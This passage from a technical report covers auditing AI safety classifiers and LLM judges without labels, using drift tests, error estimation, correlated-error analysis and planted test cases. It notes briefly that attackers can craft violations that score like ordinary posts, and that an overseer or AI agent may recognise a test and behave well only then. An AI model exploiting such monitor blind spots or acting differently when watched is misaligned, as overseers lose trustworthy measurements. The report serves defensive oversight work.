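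The rule of thumb also works badly for rare violations. Suppose a classifier's flag rate rises from 2.78% to 4.56%. With two bins, flagged and unflagged, PSI is only 0.009, even though the rise is more than six standard errors with 10,000 items per period. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for PSI, so a team can run a significance test instead of using the rule of thumb. It also notes that one small bin can dominate the index. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 8% of items adds 0.21 to PSI by itself.

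The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible score z, it compares the share of old items scoring at or below z with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap:

KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With 1,000 scores in each period, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. If violations double from 2% to 4% of traffic, the gap can't exceed 0.02, so the test needs roughly 10,000 scores per period to have an even chance of detecting the increase.

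Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, or their embeddings, instead of single scores:

MMD² = average similarity within old + average similarity within new − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Model Equality Testing uses the same form to compare answers from an API. Here, similarity is usually e^(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between two items and σ sets the scale. A permutation test then estimates how large a value would arise by chance.

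The fourth approach is to train a domain classifier, a model that predicts whether an item is old or new. The team trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half, with equal numbers of old and new items. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Getting 280 of 500 test items right is 2.7 standard errors above chance, so the old and new items probably differ.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on two image datasets altered in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. The table shows how often selected tests detected a change.

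| Test | 100 new items | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the scores of an existing image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the existing classifier's scores, which a team already has, worked best overall. With 10,000 items, this test caught all of the large changes but only 54% of the small ones.

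### Harmless shifts and undetected harm

A detected shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle of camera angles and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. The tests also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as randomly divided. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set, but this difference is also harmless.

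A classifier's accuracy can also fall without any change in the inputs, as when a platform adopts a new content policy. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a formal example in which some labels change at random, so a previously perfect classifier becomes wrong at the same rate on every kind of input.

Monitoring a summary of the inputs can also miss shifts, because many different inputs get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues think that a shift would rarely leave the scores unchanged by accident, but they don't offer their tests as a defence against attackers. An attacker can cause such a shift on purpose by learning to write violations that score like ordinary posts.

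To find out whether a detected change is harmful, they suggest labelling the items that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. These items come from the part of the traffic that has changed most, so accuracy on them is not an estimate of accuracy on all traffic.

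### One flag rate, three explanations

Suppose a classifier had a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.010 at launch, when 2% of items were violations. Its flag rate has now risen from 2.78% to 4.56%. At least three explanations fit this figure exactly. For every 100,000 items:

| | More violations | More false alarms | More violations, lower recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4,000 (4%) | 2,000 (2%) | 5,000 (5%) |
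| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Violations missed | 400 | 200 | 1,390 |
| Acceptable items wrongly flagged | 960 | 2,760 | 950 |
| Items flagged | 4,560 | 4,560 | 4,560 |
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 39% | 79% |

In the first case, the classifier works as well as before, but the platform has a growing problem with its users. In the second, most flags are now wrong, and the team should raise the threshold or retrain. In the third, the classifier misses nearly seven times as many violations as it did at launch. Collecting more unlabelled items would measure the 4.56% more precisely but wouldn't show which of the three cases is true.

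A richer signal than the flag rate doesn't remove the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a team that knows the old inputs and labels perfectly and the exact distribution of the new inputs. It proves that the team can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if this knowledge and the team's assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Without assumptions, P(y|x) could have changed in any way, and estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

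No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues give a case where the same old data and the same new inputs imply different error rates under covariate shift and label shift. The coded message from the first section is another such case. When 2% of posts were violations, the message made up 0.69% of traffic and was a violation 29% of the time. Its share could rise to 1.45% under either kind of shift. Under covariate shift, people post it more often for the same mix of reasons, and 29% of these posts are still violations. Under label shift, violations of every kind rise to 10% of all posts, and 69% of the posts with the message are violations. A classifier that lets every post with the message through would be right about 71% of them in the first case and 31% in the second.

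### Black-box shift estimation

The first column of the table gives the answer under label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays in August and 5% in January. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, the classifier's error rates for sick and healthy patients stay the same, and we can use the new flag rate to estimate how common the disease has become.

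Their method, black-box shift estimation, works for any number of classes:

w = C⁻¹μ

Each entry of the matrix C is the share of old labelled items with a given verdict and a given true label. The vector μ holds the share of new items that get each verdict, and w holds the ratio of each class's new share to its old share. With two classes, this reduces to the base-rate correction that Lee and colleagues use for LLM judges. In this example, the correction gives a violation rate of (0.0456 − 0.010) / (0.90 − 0.010) = 4%, twice the old rate.

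The method also requires that every class in the new data appeared in the old labelled data and that C is invertible, which for two classes means that recall differs from the false-positive rate. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a weak one makes the estimate noisy. Fiedler shows that errors grow in proportion to 1/J, where J is recall minus the false-positive rate. J is 0.89 in the example. For Mistral Large judging one model's biology answers, J is 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 11 points in the estimate.

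The estimate can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong. With 10,000 new items and known error rates at launch, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 4.5%. It would be just as narrow if the second column were true and the violation rate had stayed at 2%.

Label shift is a doubtful assumption for LLM judges. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses it to compare two models through a judge and states that the judge must be equally accurate on both models' outputs. This condition failed in Fiedler's biology case, where applying one model's error rates to both made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges' accuracy varied with the type of attack, the harmful behaviour requested and the category of harm. A new attack campaign can therefore change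 a judge's error rates as well as the number of violations.

### Reweighting and confidence-based estimates

Under covariate shift, old labels remain correct, so the team can reuse old labelled items by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. An item's weight is the frequency of its kind in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. For the earlier classifier that does worse outside English, suppose English falls from 90% to 50% of traffic and violations are equally common in both languages. Old English items then get a weight of 0.56 and the others a weight of 5, and weighted recall is 72.5%, the same as the figure found earlier. Reweighting can't estimate recall for a language that is missing from the old data.

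Confidence-based performance estimation instead uses the classifier's own scores. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of items scoring 0.80 really are violations. The scores then give the expected number of each kind of verdict:

- correct flags = sum of s over flagged items
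- false alarms = sum of (1 − s) over flagged items
- misses = sum of s over unflagged items
- correct passes = sum of (1 − s) over unflagged items

In an example with ten items, the four flagged items score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, which add up to 3.25 expected correct flags. The six unflagged items score 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.50 expected misses. Estimated recall is about 3.25 / 3.75, or 87%, and about 81% of flags (3.25 / 4) should be correct. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive the full distribution of each measure, which provides confidence intervals. Many earlier methods estimated only accuracy.

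The estimate depends on the classifier being well calibrated on the current data. A classifier that learned to give the coded message a score of 0.29 will keep doing so after the true probability has risen to 0.69, and the estimated number of misses will then be too low. Classifiers can also be badly miscalibrated on new formats, as Qwen3Guard was on agent logs. If a classifier gives a new kind of violation a score near zero, that violation adds almost nothing to the estimated number of misses.

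*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by recalibrating the scores on reweighted old data. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that this gave the most accurate estimates of any method tested across more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all built from US census data. It also notes that the method may fail if the correct labels change or new kinds of input appear, both of which are common in moderation. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares simpler confidence-based estimators and reports that the best one depended heavily on the case.

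### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper as their impossibility result, doesn't need calibrated scores. It works in two steps:

1. On old labelled data, choose a confidence level t so that the share of items below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On new data, take the share of items below t as the estimated error rate.

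The classifier in the example was wrong on 1.18% of items at launch. Suppose 1.18% of all the launch items had a confidence below 0.70. If 2% of today's items fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 2%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of items below 0.70 still equals the error rate after the shift, but the items below 0.70 needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a wide range of image and text benchmarks. Garg and colleagues present this as an empirical success and say the method must fail on some shifts. ATC also estimates only the total error rate, so it can't separate missed violations from false alarms.

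### Disagreement between versions of a classifier

Many slightly different classifiers can fit the same training data equally well. On familiar inputs they mostly agree, while on unfamiliar ones their verdicts may diverge. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M. During training, it learns a range of plausible settings for the classifier's last layer instead of a single one. The monitor then draws K alternative versions and measures how often each disagrees with the main classifier on a batch of m items:

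disagreement of version k = (items on which version k's verdict differs) / m

The method keeps the largest of the K disagreement values. Before deployment, the team repeats this on many batches of ordinary data to get reference values. The method raises an alarm if a new batch's largest disagreement is higher than, say, 95% of those reference values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With 50 new items and a 10% false-alarm setting, D3M detected the shift 69% of the time on heart-disease records, 74% on a newly collected set of photographs and 99% on tissue slides from other hospitals. A test for changes in the classifier's outputs detected them 46%, 12% and 87% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method that retrains models during monitoring, did better than D3M on the first two shifts. D3M's results on the heart-disease records also varied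 widely between runs.

The more relevant test used hospital records to predict deaths within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, although the data changed. D3M raised few alarms on the later data, and fewer than the methods it was compared with. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

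D3M can detect a harmful change only if the change makes plausible versions of the classifier disagree. If they all make the same mistake about a new code word, they will agree and the monitor will not raise an alert. D3M's formal guarantees hold only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. It also requires training the classifier's last layer in a particular way, so it can't monitor a judge accessed through another company's API.

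### Regime-Conditional Verification

A team can also train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this, then monitors how often the predicted error is high. The second model only needs to distinguish the items with the largest errors from those with the smallest, even if its estimates of error size are inaccurate. But without labels, the team can't confirm that it still does this after the data have changed.

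*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety classifiers. Its method, RCV, reads the classifier's internal representation when it gives its verdict, then uses one of two simple probes to estimate the probability that the verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing a violation, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something acceptable. If the estimated probability of error is above 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

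Separate probes had higher agreement with the policy than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the violations the classifiers had missed.

The probes need labels for their initial training, but not for monitoring afterwards. People or an LLM judge can provide these labels by applying the operator's policy. In the experiments, GPT-5-Nano applied the written policy to 16,422 items in one dataset and 11,708 in the other, and agreed with the existing human labels 92% and 93% of the time. The probes also learned its mistakes. Measured against the human labels, RCV's corrections improved four of the six combinations and made two worse. The larger drop was from 98.7% to 95.7%, for the classifier WildGuard on a dataset that included some of its training items.

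To detect drift, RCV counts the verdicts whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5, and those for which it is below 0.95. It keeps separate counts for safe and unsafe verdicts. The first 2,000 items set the normal rates. A sequential test similar to CUSUM then accumulates evidence that any of the four rates has risen.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on the classifier Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated attack campaigns, running each one ten times. Each campaign consisted of items from one category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had left out of the probes' training. The campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% across 19,000 items. They adapted two other monitors for comparison and also ran all three on streams without any attack.

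| Monitor | Campaign runs detected | Campaign's typical share of traffic at first alarm | False alarms on clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS on the classifier's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

About 420 campaign items would have arrived by the time of a typical RCV alarm. The setting allowed a loose 30% chance of a false alarm per stream, and the 90 clean streams were variations on a single stream. ATC failed because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the data used to set its alarm to 7.3% in later clean traffic. A stricter setting reduced its false alarms to 8 of the 90 clean streams.

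For detection alone, the ordinary KS test looks at least as good as RCV. It raised the alarm slightly later but gave no false alarms, and it needs neither probes nor policy labels. The main reason to estimate errors instead of testing for any difference is to ignore harmless changes. The experiment can't show whether RCV would do so, because almost all the campaigns did harm, mainly through missed violations, and the clean streams contained no shift.

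### When RCV asks for labels or fine-tuning

After an alarm, RCV requires 300 labelled items to retrain the probes and another 300 to test them. It accepts the new probes if, compared with before the drift, recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the false-positive rate has risen by no more than 5 points. If they fail, it requires 300 more training labels, up to 1,200 in total. If they still fail, the team has to fine-tune the classifier.

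In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, new probes passed in 79, usually at the first attempt. The median number of labels used across all 100 episodes was 600. "Repair" may overstate some of these results, because recall rose in only 44 of the 79 and the median gain was 1.4 points. The other 21 episodes called for fine-tuning. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier for one episode, chosen from a version of the experiment that allowed more labels. Fine-tuning on 480 labelled items raised the classifier's recall from 76% to 83%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding retrained probes brought the false-positive rate down to about 3% and recall to 79%. On a larger test set, however, the original classifier with retrained probes also passed, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

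RCV works only if the team can read the classifier's internal states. When the method used only Llama Guard's confidence score, it caught 10% of the model's missed violations on one dataset instead of 35%, because Llama Guard had confidently labelled many of those violations "safe".

Like confidence-based estimates, these estimates depend on calibration. Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average estimated error matches the true error rate while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and state that drift can break this condition. They also ran five sequences of successive campaigns, with RCV resetting its normal rates after each repair. In two of the sequences, the last campaign raised no alarm. Without an alarm, RCV requests no labels, so the team would not find out whether that campaign had done any harm. Labelling a small random sample on a schedule, even without an alarm, would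 catch some of these cases.

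## Auditing an overseer through consistency, disagreement and planted cases

When a classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of violation, its scores don't reveal the error. Without labelling live traffic, a team can still look for such errors by editing items and checking how the verdicts change, comparing the verdicts of several judges, or inserting cases with known answers.

### Consistency checks

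Some edits to an item should leave the verdict alone, and others should change it in a known direction.

| Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | The same answer wins |
| Reword the item without changing its meaning | The same verdict |
| Change an irrelevant detail, such as a user's name | The same verdict |
| Add a known defect, such as a wrong figure | A lower score |

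These checks work even if nobody knows the right verdict on the original item. If one of two answers is better, a judge that picks a different winner when their order is swapped must have been wrong once. Its error rate, averaged over both orders, is therefore at least half the share of verdicts that changed. The smallest Qwen3 model in Yang and colleagues' study changed 32% of its verdicts, so it was wrong at least 16% of the time.

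Passing the first three checks proves much less. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the same one after the answers are swapped, and a judge that approves everything passes all three checks. A judge can even become more consistent as it gets worse. The collapsed Mistral judge ranked proposals more consistently across runs than its predecessor did, although it gave nearly all of them the same score.

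*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how errors can persist when the prompt changes. Nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. The models' majority vote matched the reference on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Rewording the prompt raised this only to 72.5%, and reversing the label order raised it to 72.9%. The models also kept making mistakes on the same items as each other.

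Adding a defect is a stronger test, because a judge that approves everything will fail it. But it covers only the defects someone thought to add. For example, the classifier that didn't recognise the Portuguese code word would pass if the team added familiar insults. The edits can also contain mistakes. If 5% of the rewordings accidentally change the correct verdict, even a perfect judge will change 5% of its verdicts, so people should check a sample of the edits before the team relies on them.

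To look for drift, a team can repeat the same edits on the same items every week. If the edits clearly change more verdicts than before, the judge has changed. Editing recent items instead also covers new kinds of input, but the edits might then change more verdicts only because the inputs have become harder.

Relationships between labels can also reveal errors. If a policy defines two categories as mutually exclusive, a classifier that puts a post in both has made at least one error. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined such contradictions with the assumption that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Without using any labeled data, they estimated accuracy to within a few percent of the true value on four datasets.

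### Estimating error rates from agreement

Two judges that give yes-or-no verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they have error rates e₁ and e₂ and err independently, their agreement rate is

a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂

One agreement rate isn't enough to determine two judges' error rates, but three judges provide three agreement rates from which to find their three error rates. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell solve the resulting equations exactly in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper with the same title. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and judge 3 agrees with each of them on 74%.

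1. **Double each agreement rate and subtract 1.** This gives 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Each result equals (1 − 2e) for one judge times (1 − 2e) for the other.
2. **For judge 1, multiply the two results that involve it and divide by the third.** This gives 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, which equals (1 − 2e₁)².
3. **Take the square root.** 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, so e₁ is 0.10. The same steps give 0.10 for judge 2. For judge 3, 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36, so 1 − 2e₃ is 0.6 and e₃ is 0.20.

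Error rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 would produce the same agreement rates, because the square roots could also be negative. The method excludes this solution by assuming that each judge is better than chance, with an error rate below 0.50.

If the assumptions hold, 1,000 unlabelled items give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for judge 1, roughly the same as 500 human labels would. But when violations are rare, a fall in recall barely changes the overall error rate.

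Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already published a method that estimates errors separately for each class. They designed it for patient records, where several observers report on the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. For a panel of safety classifiers, it works like this:

1. **Guess the labels**, for example by majority vote.
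2. **Estimate the base rate** and each judge's recall and false-positive rate, as if the guesses were correct.
3. **Recalculate the probability that each item violates the rules**, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, suppose judges 1 and 2 each have a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, while judge 3 has 0.80 and 0.20. Judges 1 and 2 flag an item and judge 3 doesn't. The two flags each multiply the odds of a violation by 9, and judge 3's verdict divides them by 4. The item then has a 95% chance of being a violation if half of all items are violations, but only a 29% chance if 2% are.

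Here too, swapping the two labels gives a second solution that fits equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to LLM judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges err independently on items with the same true label, which is different from erring independently across all items. Suppose half of all items violate, and each of three judges misses 30% of violations but never flags an acceptable item. Each judge is then wrong 15% of the time. Even if the judges miss violations independently of each other, all their errors fall on the violating half. They therefore agree more often than they would if their errors were independent across all items, and the three-judge formula gives an error rate of 12% instead of 15%. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel,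 Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) calls that formula incorrect, and *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) offers a corrected solution for independent judges.

### When two judges share an update

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 run on the same underlying model, and an update makes both of them wrong on a particular 10% of items. On the other 90% they make errors as before, and judge 3 hasn't changed. Judges 1 and 2 now agree on 83.8% of items, up from 82%. Each agrees with judge 3 on 68.6%, down from 74%.

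| | True error rate before | True error rate after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10% | 19% | 8.9% |
| Judge 2 | 10% | 19% | 8.9% |
| Judge 3 | 20% | 20% | 27.4% |

According to the estimate, judges 1 and 2 have improved slightly and judge 3 has become much worse. A team that believed this might replace judge 3, the only judge that hasn't changed and the only one whose verdicts reveal a problem.

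More unlabelled items wouldn't help, because three independent judges with the estimated error rates would produce exactly these agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues also have a version for dependent errors. Many combinations of error rates then fit the data, so it chooses the one with the least dependence. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true error rates in two real applications, but in this example the rule would select the wrong error rates, because they fit the data without any dependence.

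Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a definitive one. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of shared errors: tests may measure the same biomarker, and all of them may work less well at some levels of severity. Some models allow for dependence, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a type that has received little testing. But the analyst generally needs to know which tests depend on each other. For LLM judges, that means knowing which ones share a model or training data, which providers often don't disclose.

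Wrongly assuming that judges' errors are independent may still be better than trusting one judge completely. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that this assumption biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

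similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better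 on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). As with preference leakage, a product's score could therefore rise because its new model resembles the judge more closely.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

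Later work measured what this does to panels of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares older open-weight models with recent frontier models on choosing the better of two answers.

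| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Unanimity among judges is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method couldn't correct these shared errors. It was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another.

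Some of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people may have a reasonable interpretation. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That estimate rests on only about 30 errors per model, and mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of it. If 3% of the labels were wrong, otherwise independent judges with a true error rate of 5% would all seem to fail on those items, and their errors would correlate at about 0.33. In the same study, adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for the open-weight judges, but those judges made many more errors of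 their own, so a few bad labels mattered less.

Studies disagree about whether using different model families reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found almost no difference, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Mixing strong and weak models worked better for Hossain and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the three frontier models in the table was still more accurate than a vote of this larger panel, so a weaker judge may be more useful for exposing shared errors than for deciding cases.

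Shared errors also affect tests for change. If ten judges score 100 items, the team has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent items. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a test that treated all the votes as independent reported a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per item. A team that pools votes to compare this month with last month will be overconfident in the same way.

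### The no-knowledge alarm

Disagreement can also prove that at least one judge is wrong, without any assumption about how the judges' errors are related. If two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, they can't both be perfect. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that extends this reasoning to standards below perfect accuracy. A team chooses a minimum accuracy, and the method checks whether all the judges could have met it under any possible count of correct labels. If they couldn't have, at least one judge fell below the minimum.

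For example, in a 2024 paper by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, three models marked another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems as right or wrong. Suppose the team requires each marker to identify more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones.

- Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong. It can have found more than half of the wrong answers only if there were fewer than 54.
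- GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as right. It can have accepted more than half of the right answers only if there were fewer than 94, which means more than 187 wrong ones.

The number of wrong answers can't be both below 54 and above 187, so at least one marker failed. In fact, both did. Mistral found only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 right ones.

The alarm doesn't show which judge failed, and it can miss a failure. The third judge, Claude Haiku, met the requirement, but a team that had paired it with Mistral would have received no alarm, because the two judges' totals were compatible with both having passed. If every judge fails in the same way, there is no disagreement to detect.

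Comparing verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing totals. Each time two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. After the shared update in the earlier example, judges 1 and 3 disagree on 31.4% of items, so at least one of them must be less than 85% accurate, however closely their errors are related. Judges 1 and 2 disagree on only 16.2%, so a team using only those two would get no alarm, even though both are now only 81% accurate.

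The best-known example of the alarm seems to contain a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, applies it to two graders who judged 25 comparisons of chatbot answers as A better, B better or a tie. A group of researchers gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. The paper reports an alarm for any required accuracy above 46% on each verdict. But if the correct labels were 6, 15 and 4, the researchers could have got 5, 10 and 4 of them right, and GPT-4 could have got 4, 15 and 3. Both would then be at least two thirds accurate on every verdict, so these totals justify an alarm only for requirements above two thirds. GPT-4 matched human experts on about 14% of the ties, a failure that an alarm set at 50% would have missed.

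Totals are even less informative when violations are rare. If one classifier flags 2% of posts and another flags 4%, the difference raises an alarm only if the team requires more than 98% accuracy on both violating and acceptable posts. The team can detect more if it knows a minimum violation rate. If each classifier must catch at least 90% of violations, their flags must overlap on at least 80% of violations. When at least 2% of posts are violations, that overlap must cover at least 1.6% of all posts. If it is smaller, at least one classifier has missed its target.

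A policy change can also set off an alarm. If one judge still applies last month's policy while the other applies the new one, they can disagree often enough to trigger it, even though each follows its policy perfectly.

### Planted cases

Airport security provides a precedent for testing an overseer with known cases. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners' ordinary work gives little evidence of how well they would spot one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored X-ray images of weapons to some of the images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this system, which gives screeners practice and identifies those who miss too many threats.

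A team can test a safety classifier in the same way by inserting violations into its input stream. Nobody has to label them, because the team knows what it inserted. It might take a harmless log of an AI agent's actions and add a step that copies a password to an outside server. To test an LLM judge, it can change one figure in a correct answer. The team also needs to plant acceptable items that look suspicious. Otherwise it won't notice if the classifier catches more violations only because it flags more of everything.

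Planting violations avoids most of the labeling needed to find rare ones. To detect the fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 in the earlier example, a team can plant about 200 violations instead of having people label 10,000 random items. Planted items can also follow current topics and formats, unlike the items in an old anchor set.

Planted cases can also test the steps after the verdict. Discord's bug kept accounts banned after reviewers had cleared them. A test account that posted a harmless picture resembling prohibited material would have revealed the bug if someone had checked whether the account worked again after being cleared.

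Planted cases could raise the number of flags enough to look like drift on a dashboard. Adding 200 violations to 100,000 ordinary items, for example, would raise it from 2,780 to about 2,960. The team should exclude the planted items from its statistics and training data, and keep harmful ones away from users.

### Realism and recognition

Recall on planted cases equals recall on real violations only if the two are equally hard to catch. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of familiar violations, the only kind the team plants, but 50% of a new kind that makes up 30% of real violations. Its true recall is 81.5%, but its recall on the planted cases will stay at 95%.

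Planted cases can also contain accidental clues that they are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. If one language model writes all the planted violations, they may share a style that real ones lack. A team can check for this by training a domain classifier to distinguish planted violations from real ones confirmed by people. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the two groups differ in ways an overseer could also pick up.

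An overseer that recognises a test might judge it more strictly than ordinary traffic, which would make its measured recall too high. If the team tests the overseer by giving an AI agent a tempting opportunity to break a rule, the agent may also recognise the test and behave well, leaving the overseer nothing to catch. The team can avoid this second problem by inserting a finished log that already contains the violation, though the overseer might still recognise the test.

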